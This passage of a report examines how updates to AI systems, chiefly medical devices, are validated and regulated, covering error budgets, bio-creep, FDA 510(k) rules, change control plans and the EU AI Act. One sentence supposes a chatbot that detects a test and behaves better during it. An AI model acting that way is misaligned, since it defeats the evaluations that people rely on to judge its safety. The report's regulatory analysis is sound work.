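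In the researchers' experiments, the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed ten updates in each of 20 runs. For the drug analyst, the false positive rate reached 9.8% when every update went into use unchecked, but stayed at or below 4.5% with the method. The method kept 82% of the statistical power of an ideal procedure with perfect information about which updates were valid. Reusing one fixed set of simulated studies to check every update let through versions with false positive rates above 5% in a fifth of the runs. For a second analyst, which decided whether to launch product features, the highest false positive rates were 18.3% without checks and 4.4% with the method.

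The guarantee applies only to the scenarios tested, and holds only if real data follows the same distribution as the simulated data. In 690 other drug-study scenarios, the false positive rate was above 5% in at most 24, and never above 5.8%. The method also assumes that a version stays fixed between updates. It can't distinguish a simulated study from a real one.

The error budget also works for the hospital alarm, because it applies to any risk that has a valid confidence bound. But the validator could easily simulate thousands of drug studies, while testing the alarm requires real patients with known outcomes. If the manufacturer divides a total error of 2.5% by the same formula and keeps the earlier assumptions, the first update needs about 360 patients who deteriorate, the fifth about 660 and the tenth about 790, all of them new. If one patient in ten deteriorates, the tenth test needs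 nearly 8,000 patients.

A chatbot is closer to the original setting, because a developer can write new harmful requests after freezing each version. But real users' requests may differ from the developer's, and the guarantee would fail if the model detected a test and behaved better during it.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a sequential test that checks outcomes only where two versions of a model disagree. If the versions disagree on 1.5% of cases, their accuracy can't differ by more than 1.5 points. Once enough cases have confirmed that rate, a developer who tolerates a 2-point difference could approve the update without checking any outcomes. In experiments on classification tasks, 56% of harmless updates passed this way. An update that adds a modality would seldom qualify, because it tends to change many more predictions.

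Balachandran's method also uses one error budget to limit false verdicts across an unlimited series of updates. However, each test compares the new version with the one in use, so the losses it tolerates can still add up to bio-creep.

### When the update changes the inputs

Adding a modality makes the assumptions behind all these methods harder to meet. The 2019 study allows new input features. For example, stroke-detection software that reads brain scans might later use patients' health records too. Feng and colleagues warn that such a change needs special care, because both the records and the pattern of missing entries can change over time. L2A allows updates to affect the data, for example by increasing X-ray orders, but only if each shift stays within a set limit.

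Sun and colleagues proved that old test scenarios can be almost worthless for a new input. They built a version that uses a feature of the drug-study data that none of the existing scenarios varied. This version is very likely to pass validation, yet its false positive rate approaches 100% as that feature becomes more extreme. The reference analysis ignores the feature, so its performance would not reveal the problem. The equivalent for the alarm would be an update that does well in every test because all the test X-rays came from one machine.

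Their remedy is to add scenarios whenever a version uses information that the existing ones don't vary, and never to remove any. To enforce this, each update declares which inputs its decisions depend on, and the software blocks access to anything else. For the alarm, adding X-rays would mean adding tests for different machines, image ages and missing images, which every later update would also have to pass. But someone still has to think of the right scenarios, because an error budget can't compensate for a type of input that nobody tested.

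### Fixed references, reserved data and rollback

The simplest protection against bio-creep is to keep the original version running and compare every update with it. FDA also asks manufacturers with change plans to consider the cumulative effect of their changes. To protect improvements, the manufacturer should also compare each update with the best version so far. If the original catches 80% of deteriorating patients and a later version has been shown to catch 86%, a 2-point margin then requires the next update to catch at least 84%, instead of 78%.

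A fixed reference can perform worse as patients and treatments change. If the original's detection rate drops to 70%, a rule that lets updates score 2 points below the original would accept 68%. An absolute minimum, such as the detection rate in the original requirement, prevents this. A new modality may also need its own reference. Later versions of a chatbot can be compared with the original text-only version on text, but their understanding of images has to be compared with that of the first approved version that accepts images.

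If a manufacturer reuses reserved test data and reveals only whether each version passed, later versions can still depend on earlier results. With five updates, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 possible tests, depending on which versions passed. Dividing a 2.5% error rate equally among them leaves 0.08% for each, which makes good updates hard to approve. Feng and colleagues recover some of the lost statistical power by passing an approved version's share of the error rate on to later tests and by allowing for the similarity between successive versions. These methods don't help if the reserved records lack the new input, so the manufacturer has to reserve new test data when it adds X-rays.

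A low error rate across many products is also little assurance that a long series of updates to one product will be free of errors. Sunaryono's rule allowed a false improvement rate of at most 1.7%. At that maximum rate, ten independent updates to the alarm would have about a 16% chance of including at least one false improvement.

Rolling back to an earlier version limits how long a bad update stays in use, but someone has to notice the problem first. When Balachandran deliberately introduced worse versions, the test took a median of 964 cases to detect them. That is about a month on a ward with 1,000 patients a month, assuming outcomes are known immediately.

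The hospital also has to keep the old software, its alarm threshold and its inputs. If nurses have begun to record vital signs less often because the alarm now uses X-rays, the original version may do worse than it did in validation. Running it silently beside the current version would show whether it is still safe to go back to.

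## When the law requires a new assessment

A manufacturer that has run every comparison in the last two sections may still not be free to release its update. Regulators can't review every software fix, so the law distinguishes changes to an authorised product that a manufacturer may make alone from changes that require a new assessment. The US and EU tests, neither of which mentions modalities, depend on how a change affects the product's safety and performance, and on whether it alters the intended use, meaning the purpose for which a regulator authorised the product.

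### The US rule for medical devices

Most moderate-risk devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission that compares a new device with one already legally sold. Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), the manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) if a later change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change in the intended use. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how to apply this rule to software.

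The word "could" makes the test broad. A manufacturer that considers a significant effect possible has to submit even if all its own tests succeed. Improvements count as well as harms, so a change meant to improve patients' outcomes significantly is likely to need a submission. For example, a company that adds X-rays so that its alarm will catch more deteriorating patients would struggle to argue that the change couldn't have a significant effect.

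For other changes, FDA provides a flowchart. A change made only to strengthen cybersecurity, or only to return the software to its cleared specification, usually needs no submission. Any other change usually needs one if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

- Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control?
- Does it require a new or altered safeguard against serious harm?
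- Could it significantly affect clinical performance that is tied to the intended use?

The manufacturer answers these questions itself. If it decides that no submission is necessary, it records its reasons and keeps them on file in case an FDA investigator asks to see them. If a submission is necessary, the company may not sell the changed device until FDA clears it, according to FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017). A shorter form, the Special 510(k), may be available. FDA's *Is a new 510(k) required for a modification to the device?* describes it as suited to changes that don't affect the intended use or the fundamental technology. A network that processes images might well be too different from one that processes vital signs for the change to qualify.

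The manufacturer must compare each changed version with the device as FDA last cleared it, not with the previous version. Several small changes can therefore add up to require a submission, which limits bio-creep, but each newly cleared version becomes the reference for later changes.

### How the US rule treats a new source, field or modality

A new data source may or may not require a new assessment. In one of FDA's examples, a patient monitor needs a software change to recognise a new version of its blood-oxygen sensor. The sensor's specifications for collecting and processing data have not changed, so the manufacturer only has to document the update. If the new sensors read two points lower, as in the earlier monitoring example, the alarm might catch a different share of patients, which could change the answer to the third question in the list. Claiming compatibility with a type of device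 that the original clearance didn't cover may also require a new 510(k).

A new field will usually require a submission, because the manufacturer normally has to retrain the model to use it. FDA gives the example of an intensive-care alarm for dangerous heart rhythms, which needs a new 510(k) when a change to its detection algorithm affects sensitivity and specificity. Adding patients' ages to the hospital alarm would probably affect both as well.

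The law almost always requires a new assessment when a modality is added. Another example is a brain monitor that displays two measures calculated from electrical signals on the scalp. If the manufacturer adds a third measure calculated from the same signals, FDA requires a new submission, because an error in the new calculation could mislead a doctor and nothing in the cleared device guards against that error. If a new calculation on existing data requires a submission, then adding X-rays, which could be unreadable or belong to another patient, surely does too.

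FDA treats removing one of the brain monitor's measures more leniently because it introduces no new risk. That reasoning doesn't apply to an AI model's inputs. The brain monitor only displayed the measure, but the alarm uses its inputs to calculate a risk, and models can perform much worse when an input is missing.

Two similar changes can also have different results. In one FDA example, a surgical robot stops when its position sensors disagree, and its manufacturer wants fewer unnecessary stops. If the new software calculates the movement better and still meets the cleared limit, the question about safeguards does not trigger a new 510(k). If the manufacturer widens the limit, it needs a new 510(k), even if its own analysis shows that the wider limit is safe. A precise specification for the alarm, such as a minimum detection rate for each X-ray machine, would therefore make later decisions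 easier.

### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU AI Act puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and software that ranks job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against requirements on data, accuracy, robustness, human oversight and other matters. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, analyses what happens when the system later changes. Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification, and its parts fit together like this:

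substantial modification = not planned in the initial assessment AND (affects compliance OR changes the intended purpose)

Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment even if the system stays with its current user.

It is unclear how much a change must affect compliance to count. The definition covers a change if compliance "is affected" as a result. *Recital 128*, in the European Commission's edition, refers to changes that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. Recitals guide interpretation but, unlike the articles, aren't binding. Attaching an image encoder to the alarm would almost certainly qualify under the recital's wording, but a manufacturer might argue from the definition that the alarm still meets every requirement, so compliance is unaffected. That argument looks weak for a new modality,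 because the original assessment contains no evidence about X-rays, but it could work for a new source.

Article 43(4) has an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The recital describes this learning as automatic adaptation, which is different from engineers training a new version on X-rays and then releasing it. The manufacturer may not need the exception, though, because the definition of a substantial change already excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial assessment. Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how much to include in that assessment. A vague sentence about possible future inputs shouldn't be enough, since nobody could have used it to assess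 X-rays.

In an example from Schnurr, a retailer uses high-risk software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. Its human resources department extends the software to internal promotions, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. These changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment didn't cover them. The example doesn't show whether adding video alone would be enough, because the software's purpose changed too. But Schnurr's proposed list of technical changes that can alter a system's risks includes new data modalities. Schnurr treats some other changes as uncertain, such as routine retraining on the last twelve months of applications, or a supplier replacing the underlying language model with a newer version.

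The retailer would also take on the legal duties of a provider, because under Article 25 whoever substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its new provider. A hospital that connected its own X-ray model to a purchased alarm could take on the same duties. The original manufacturer would normally have to give the new provider information and technical access.

Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, a new assessment doesn't have to repeat tests of aspects that the change didn't affect. This gives manufacturers a reason to freeze the old model. If the alarm's original weights and output are unchanged for patients without an X-ray, the manufacturer can show that the software handles any given set of vital signs as it did before. The manufacturer would still need evidence that these patients resemble those in the old tests. If it retrained every weight, it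 could hardly claim that any aspect of the model's performance was unaffected.

This scheme works poorly for general-purpose chatbots, which usually have no initial conformity assessment against which to compare a version with image input. Their developers have separate duties under the Act.

### When the EU rules begin to apply

The high-risk requirements are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

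Systems on the market before those dates are exempt from the high-risk requirements unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If a manufacturer began selling the alarm in 2025 and adds X-rays in 2027, the alarm can remain exempt after August 2028. If it adds them in 2029, the whole product probably has to comply, including the part that reads vital signs. Manufacturers therefore have an incentive to rush out new inputs before the deadline, or to avoid adding them afterwards. The incentive is weaker for systems intended for public authorities, because their providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

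### EU medical device law and the proposed reform

Medical AI in Europe must also satisfy the Medical Device Regulation. For the highest-risk devices, changes that could affect safety and performance need approval from the notified body, the independent organisation that assessed the device. This wording is close to that of the US test. An EU expert group has published a flowchart and examples of significant and non-significant software changes, but it wrote them to determine when devices certified under the older EU directives could keep their certificates.

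The same X-ray update could therefore be both a significant change under device law and a substantial modification under the AI Act. The two assessments can take place together, but the manufacturer must meet both sets of requirements. The July 2026 regulation allows the Commission to limit some AI Act requirements where device law already protects patients equally well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones.

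The Commission proposed a wider reform of device law in December 2025. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, describe it as it stood on 26 August 2026, when Parliament and the Council had not yet agreed on a text and could still delay, rewrite or reject it. The proposal would introduce predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer lists future changes and gets them authorised along with the device. Freyer and colleagues welcome the plans but expect them to help only with changes that a manufacturer can foresee when it applies. For example, a manufacturer could include chest X-rays in its plan if it already intended to add them, but not recordings of patients' breathing if it only discovered two years later that they were useful.

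### The United Kingdom and Japan

Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 derive from the older EU directives. Manufacturers that rely on an approved body, the British equivalent of a notified body, must tell it if they plan substantial changes to their quality system or product range. For the highest-risk devices, design changes that could affect compliance with the essential safety requirements need further approval.

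In Japan, changes to an approved device need approval unless they are minor, in which case the manufacturer only has to notify the authorities. Since September 2020, under a scheme called IDATEN, a manufacturer has also been able to get a plan for later changes approved in advance and then make each planned change after giving notice. The EU is still debating a similar scheme.

### Software updates in cars

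Cars raise a similar problem, since a manufacturer can change how a car interprets camera images long after selling it. UN Regulation No. 156, which applies in the EU, Japan and other countries that have adopted it, requires carmakers to assess every software update before releasing it. They must determine whether the update affects any approved system, whether it adds or alters functions, and whether the earlier test results still apply to the vehicle. If the update affects the approval, the carmaker needs an extension or a new approval. The United States doesn't approve car models in advance, so manufacturers there certify their own compliance.

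An update to the music player would pass this check easily. A retrained camera network for automatic emergency braking might fail it, because the braking tests used the old network. Adding a radar would also change the equipment described in the approval documents, so the carmaker would probably need at least an extension of the approval.

For new modalities, the question about test results is better than the US question about significant effects. A manufacturer can honestly disagree with a regulator about whether X-rays "could significantly affect" an alarm, but it can't deny that the old tests contained no X-rays. The car rules also give approved software an identification number, which changes whenever an update leads to an extension or a new approval. This makes it easier to check whether a car is running the approved software.

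### When the inputs change but the product doesn't

These rules apply when someone changes the product, so they don't require a new assessment merely because it begins to receive different data. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second, from another company, uses that estimate to set the threshold for a deterioration alarm. The first company recalibrates its model under an approved plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm now receives risk scores unlike those it was validated on and may perform worse. The first company's update isn't a substantial modification, and the second company hasn't modified its system, so neither system needs a new assessment.

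A language model inside a medical product can cause the same problem. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) notes that the model's developer may retrain it and so change how the product behaves without any action by the hospital. The product's maker is responsible for compliance but may have no contractual way to get the documentation it needs from the model's developer. Khan and Saeed recommend making that documentation a condition of purchase. A contract could also require advance notice of every new version so the product's maker can test it first.

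Until the law covers such cases better, protection depends mainly on monitoring. The breast-screening system that caught far fewer cancers on Philips machines was already licensed for them, so a rule about product changes would not have revealed the problem.

### How easily should a change trigger a new assessment?

Critics argue that broad triggers for reassessment discourage useful updates. Freyer and colleagues report that the cost and paperwork of reassessment often lead manufacturers to sell AI models that never change after release. Schnurr warns that reading "substantial modification" broadly could have a similar effect. Both claims are plausible, but neither paper includes a count of the updates that companies abandoned. Both papers also have ties to industry, which has an interest in the outcome. One of Freyer's co-authors works at Philips, and Schnurr's paper belongs to a series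 that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, although those companies are not responsible for its contents.

The same dispute arose in the United States. In 2011, FDA published a draft to replace its 1997 guidance on device changes. According to the National Law Review, the draft caused such an uproar that Congress ordered the agency to withdraw it and start again. FDA states in the final 2017 versions that they are not meant to change policy significantly. The dispute shows how strongly the industry objected, but it doesn't show whether patients would have lost good updates. The earlier simulation of approval policies with growing patient data is better evidence that leaving a model unchanged can be harmful, because the model that never changed ended far behind the others.

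The argument against narrow triggers is that harmful updates can look harmless to the people who make them. Image training weakened LLaMA-2's refusals without lowering its general test scores, and some of the apparent improvements in Sunaryono's experiments were not real. A manufacturer that decides for itself whether a change is significant could, in good faith, miss weakened refusals or accept a false improvement. However, these results come from research models and don't show how often companies release harmful updates to authorised products.

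An invented example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that 100 patients deteriorate on a ward each month. A good update catches four more of them, a bad one catches four fewer, and a review takes six months but stops every bad update. Reviewing a good update then costs 24 missed patients. If a bad update would otherwise run for a year before anyone noticed, reviewing it saves 48. If π is the share of updates that are bad, review does more good than harm when

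48π > 24(1 − π)

which means when more than a third of updates are bad. If monitoring would reveal a bad update within a month, review saves only four patients for each one, and the share would have to exceed 86%. Fast monitoring therefore weakens the case for reviewing routine updates. The calculation leaves out rare but severe failures, and it ignores the possibility that companies test more carefully when they expect a review.

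The argument for a broad trigger is much stronger for a new modality than for routine retraining. Manufacturers seldom add a modality, so reviewing each addition adds relatively little work overall, and they have to collect new evidence anyway. Monitoring is also weakest just after the change. By contrast, manufacturers may retrain on more data of the same kind every few months, and if each retraining required a full review, the approved version could always be out of date.

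Leaving routine updates to manufacturers still allows bio-creep. Schnurr suggests that the EU could check periodically whether a series of minor updates has become a substantial modification, but acknowledges that this would add to the burden on companies. The US approach of comparing an updated device with the last cleared one is a simpler safeguard.

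## Predetermined change control plans for medical AI

When a manufacturer launches a device, it often knows that it will later want to retrain the model or support more equipment. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets it get permission for such changes in advance. The plan describes each future change and the tests it must pass, and the FDA authorises the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then release any change that follows the plan without a new submission.

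### From a proposal to a law

FDA introduced these plans in its 2019 discussion paper on AI software that changes after release. In that version, a plan had two parts: a list of intended changes and a protocol for making and testing them. The current version adds a third part, which assesses the benefits and risks. Fibresolve, the lung-diagnosis program that gained patient data, has a predetermined change control plan.

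Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* that FDA accepted some plans before Congress had explicitly authorised it to do so. Congress granted this authority in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the main US law on drugs and medical devices. Under this section, a change needs no new submission if it is consistent with a plan that FDA has approved or cleared. The device must stay within its intended use and, if it reached the market through a 510(k), remain substantially equivalent to the older device that FDA compared it with. Section 515C covers all medical devices, including those without software.

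FDA published draft guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in April 2023 and the final version on 4 December 2024. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a webinar for manufacturers, lists the main differences from the draft. The final version covers all AI rather than only machine learning, specifies which types of submission can include a plan, and mentions more kinds of change.

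FDA reissued the December 2024 guidance on 18 August 2025, apparently without changing the policy. FDA's announcement of the new edition lists no changes. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same review routes, flowchart and example scenarios as the December text, and a phrase that the law firm Knobbe Martens quotes from the new introduction was also in the old one. These summaries are too short to rule out smaller edits. Some later papers, such as *AEGIS*, date the framework to August 2025, but all its main parts were in the December 2024 text.

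### The three parts of a plan

One of the FDA's examples is the intensive-care alarm from the start of this report. Its manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms while keeping the detection rate within a fixed margin of the original device's.

**The description of modifications** lists each planned change and the reason for it. FDA recommends limiting these to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. For example, "retrain on new patients to reduce false alarms, using the same vital signs" is specific enough to review, unlike "improve the model." The description also covers how often updates will occur, whether software or people will make them, and whether every hospital will get the same version. A plan can also cover a model that adapts itself to each hospital, but FDA suggests that the manufacturer limit how far the model may change.

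In the **modification protocol**, the manufacturer describes how it will collect data, retrain the model, measure performance, and release the update for each change. For the alarm, the manufacturer would specify which patients' records it will use, how doctors will decide whether a patient really deteriorated, which parts of the model may change, and how nurses will learn about the new version. It also sets the margin and the statistical test in advance. The test records must stay separate from the training records, and FDA expects the manufacturer to compare each update with both the original device and the latest version, which limits bio-creep.

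If a new version fails its test, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the version. The manufacturer may test again only if an investigation finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. Retesting is reasonable if, for example, a file transfer corrupted the test data, but a manufacturer that is too ready to find such causes gives a bad version more chances to pass.

**The impact assessment** compares the original device with versions that each include one change, and describes the benefits and risks. It then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Suppose the alarm's plan covers both retraining and a new brand of blood-oxygen sensor. Retraining might make the alarm less responsive to small drops in blood oxygen. That could be harmless with the old sensor but dangerous with a new one that reads slightly high, because both changes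 would make the alarm more likely to miss a drop.

### Following the plan, and departing from it

FDA's flowchart has two main questions: whether the description of modifications includes the change, and whether the manufacturer followed the methods in the protocol and met the performance criteria. If both answers are yes, the manufacturer documents and releases the change. Otherwise, the ordinary rule on new submissions applies. Because a plan lists only changes that would normally need a submission, a change that departs from the plan will usually need one.

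A manufacturer that departs from its plan needs a new submission, even if the modified model tests well. In another FDA example, the plan for software that recommends ventilator settings allows retraining for patients with a particular condition. The manufacturer retrains and tests the model, but has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding the correct answer) from the one in the plan. Because of that difference, the manufacturer needs a new submission even though the plan listed the retraining.

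A planned change can also improve a model in ways the plan didn't cover. In FDA's alarm example, one retrained model has the same detection and false-alarm rates as before but can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer can't advertise this ability under the plan, because the protocol contains no method for testing such predictions.

An authorised plan is binding, although FDA's guidance is not. A device that departs from its plan generally becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", which makes it illegal to ship across state lines. FDA can seize such devices or ask a court to stop their sale. However, a manufacturer can skip a planned change or file an ordinary submission for it instead.

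Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission, although the shorter Special 510(k) may be enough if well-established methods exist to evaluate the change. A plan also applies only to the version of the device with which FDA authorised it. If the alarm's manufacturer gets X-ray input cleared through an ordinary submission, it has to include its retraining plan in that submission to keep using the plan. This makes sense because the manufacturer chose the plan's tests and margins for a model that received only vital signs.

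### Which new inputs a plan can cover

Under FDA's guidance, a plan may include new sources of the same type of signal, such as another make or model of scanner, but only "limited modifications related to new types of inputs", such as adding the patient's age. The guidance doesn't define "limited" or specify whether a plan can include a new modality.

The table applies the rule to the hospital alarm. The last column is a judgement based on FDA's examples, and FDA would decide each case on its own facts.

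| Change to the alarm | Closest FDA example | Could a plan cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on more patients, same vital signs | Retraining the intensive-care alarm | Yes |
| Accept another maker's bedside monitor | Feeding-tube software that gains new X-ray machines | Yes |
| Add the patient's age | Age as a new input | Probably |
| Add chest X-rays | None | Doubtful |
| Claim to predict instability before it begins | The retrained alarm with a new ability | Unlikely |

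"Limited" could refer to the size of the new input or to its effect on the device. Age is limited in both senses, because it is a single number and a retrained model would probably still depend mostly on the vital signs. A chest X-ray is far larger and could outweigh the vital signs in some patients. The manufacturer could make the input small by reducing the X-ray to a single figure for fluid in the lungs, but would still have to validate the conversion.

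Fibresolve shows that a plan can cover new inputs. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues explain that the updated program had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, and that its maker had to compare the two versions in patient subgroups. But the update added only three values to a program that reads images, so it is a weak precedent for adding images to a program that reads numbers.

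The last row of the table covers a change to the device's indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients it is for. FDA thinks most such changes would be hard to assess in advance, but it allows exceptions, such as specifying that the device can work with an additional piece of equipment.

### Would naming the thermographic camera have been enough?

In the skin-lesion example from the first section, the software analyses features of a lesion, such as its colour and how its area changes over time, to help a primary care provider with a diagnosis. The manufacturer's plan allows the software to run on phones and tablets whose two-dimensional camera meets minimum specifications, provided that it reaches a minimum level of performance on them.

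The manufacturer then tests two more smartphones. Both cameras meet the specifications, and the software performs equivalently to the baseline, so the manufacturer can support the phones without a new submission. It updates the labelling and tells users which phones now work. The plan didn't have to name the phones, so it could also cover models that did not exist when FDA authorised it.

FDA says a thermographic camera requires a new submission because the plan did not specify the new camera technology and the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

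Despite that explanation, the manufacturer would probably have had to do more than put "thermographic cameras" on its list. Under the guidance, a planned change has to be specific and testable, a new type of input has to be "limited", and some changes may be unsuitable for a plan whatever the device. FDA would also have reviewed the list before authorising it, and could have asked the manufacturer to remove the camera.

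To have a realistic chance, the plan would have needed a full protocol for thermal images. The protocol would have to specify the camera's temperature resolution, its distance from the skin, and how to retrain the model. It would also have to cover how the manufacturer would establish which lesions were cancerous, and what the software should do if the room is hot or no thermal image is available.

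The hardest part is choosing the size of the test before collecting any thermal images. Suppose the manufacturer expects the old and new versions to disagree on 20% of cancers and sets a margin of 5 points. To give an equally good new version an 80% chance of passing, it needs about 628 cancers, each photographed with both cameras, by the formula for comparing two versions on the same cases. If the versions turn out to disagree on 30%, that chance falls to about 63%. A pilot study would give a better estimate of the disagreement rate. So a manufacturer that had already tried thermal images on a few hundred patients could perhaps write an acceptable plan, but one that only thought they might be useful some day could not.

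The example also shows why a plan should specify what a sensor measures. A thermographic camera also produces two-dimensional images, so a specification that covered only resolution and image size might have appeared to allow it. Specifying "a visible-light camera with at least this resolution" would clearly exclude it.

### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers have used these plans so far. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which 43 (5.4%) had a plan.

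The researchers also checked how much about each plan was public. They found a list of changes for 90% of the plans, a protocol for 83%, a way of notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. Of the plans with a public notification method, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions, the most common method, and 30% included writing to users directly. Changing the labelling alone is a weak form of notice, because a nurse who relies on an alarm every day may never reread its instructions.

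*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* covers 870 radiology AI devices up to April 2026. Of these, 34 (about 4%) had a plan. That share understates current use because it includes devices from before plans existed. The FDA cleared 22 of the 34 in 2025.

Most of the changes in these radiology plans involved retraining on more data, supporting more equipment or improving the algorithm. Neither study reports how many plans add a new type of input. These categories of change suggest that such plans are uncommon, and Fibresolve may be unusual.

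The radiology researchers scored each plan's public documents from 0 to 8, based on FDA's recommendations. The scores covered the whole range and averaged 5. For nine of the 34 devices, FDA's database conflicted with the device's public summary, and the researchers had to work out which was right. No summary described continuous performance monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining.

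The plans may still contain such triggers. FDA asks manufacturers to describe their monitoring and retraining triggers in the protocol, but doesn't list either among the items to include in public summaries. The summaries can also leave out trade secrets. A hospital therefore can't tell from the public record whether the manufacturer will notice when a new scanner lowers the model's accuracy, or whether the hospital has to detect that itself.

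It isn't clear why so few devices have change control plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that companies with different levels of experience have obtained them. Dabek and colleagues suspect there are barriers that nobody has identified yet, and they see a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices.

One likely barrier to using these plans is that manufacturers must do the extra work before they know whether they will make the change. Suppose that adding a change to a plan takes two months of extra work, and that a separate submission later would take six. Adding the change saves time on average only if the manufacturer is more than one-third likely to make it. Retraining easily meets that threshold, but a new modality that the company is still exploring may not. Manufacturers that never intend to update a device don't need a plan,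 so low use is not necessarily a sign of failure.

### The international principles

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* in 2026. It covers all medical software, with or without AI. Under its principles, a plan should be limited to specific changes, based on risk and evidence, transparent to users, and managed throughout the product's life. The plan's three parts closely match those in FDA's version, although IMDRF calls the modification protocol a "change plan".

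Under these principles, every change in a plan must stay within the product's original intended use. In the document's example, using newer data to extend a model to more of an existing patient population may be acceptable if the intended use already covers those patients.

This limit concerns the purpose of the software, so it doesn't exclude new kinds of data. An alarm that receives X-rays is still meant to detect patients who are getting worse. But a new modality is often useful for something else. In the Michigan study from the first section, X-rays hardly helped predict deterioration but were much better at identifying patients who could safely go home. A manufacturer with the same results would have little reason to add X-rays for the alarm's original purpose, and it couldn't use a plan to turn the alarm into a tool for deciding whom to discharge.

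The IMDRF document has no legal force, and it doesn't define which types of change are acceptable. Some countries don't accept plans, and those that do may disagree about which changes need approval. The same X-ray update could therefore follow an authorised plan in one country and need a full new assessment in another. If the manufacturer releases the update only where it is allowed, hospitals in different countries will run different versions, and the manufacturer will have to monitor each one.

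The document also suggests that a manufacturer can reduce the initial burden by launching its product without a plan and including one in its first submission for a change. By then the manufacturer has seen the product in use and has a better idea of which changes are worth planning.

### Generative AI devices

Plans of this kind work best when the manufacturer controls the model, but a company that builds a medical device on someone else's language model may not have that control. On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, to ask how it should regulate such products. The paper is not guidance. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), it contains 26 questions on subjects including risk, testing before release, monitoring and AI agents.

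Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* summarises the main proposals. FDA would set its requirements according to how much a device's output matters to the patient and how independently the device acts. Testing would loosely follow the training of doctors, with an examination on benchmark cases and then confirmation in clinical use. After release, the manufacturer might have to monitor both its product and the foundation model, which is the general-purpose model the product is built on.

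FDA also raises the possibility that the developer of a foundation model could file information about it with the agency, for use in reviews of devices built on the model. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use. Each device company would still have to show its own product is safe and effective.

Abou Mrad and colleagues report that the discussion paper suggests manufacturers could rerun the benchmark on a modified device. This would help detect forgetting, but a benchmark of written cases can't measure how well a medical chatbot reads photographs of rashes. The comparison with doctors suggests that the chatbot would need training and assessment on images, since a doctor who passed a written exam would still need both before interpreting scans.

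The proposals have no track record yet. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

The comment period on the proposals closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using both independence and the consequences of errors to assess risk, but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay useful products and discourage investment. The Chamber also wants FDA to exclude software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a medical device. Its members include device manufacturers and developers of foundation models, which would bear much of the cost of stricter rules, but also hospitals and employers that pay for health insurance.

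Abou Mrad and colleagues propose that manufacturers using an AI judge to choose an update under an authorised plan should also document an independent clinical evaluation. They note that FDA's guidance on plans sets no accuracy threshold for AI judges, and that the discussion paper doesn't specify what evidence an update chosen by a judge needs. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their requirements are practical. The proposal still seems sensible for a new modality, because a judge that has proved reliable on written answers may be unable to tell whether an answer fits a photograph.

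### Changes that nobody foresaw

The main criticism of these plans, which Freyer and colleagues make of the proposed EU version, is that makers of innovative AI devices often can't foresee the changes they will want, such as adding the breathing recordings in the last section's example.

Supporters can reply that most updates are predictable. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, argues that without plans, repeated submissions could delay improvements that companies already expect to make as they collect more data. The radiology review gives some support to this view, since most of the planned changes it covered were routine. But it includes only changes that companies put in a plan, so it can't show how many useful changes they thought of too late to include.

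A manufacturer can also revise its plan after launch. It has to file another submission, but FDA says it will focus its review on what has changed. This means the manufacturer doesn't have to predict its product's development as far ahead.

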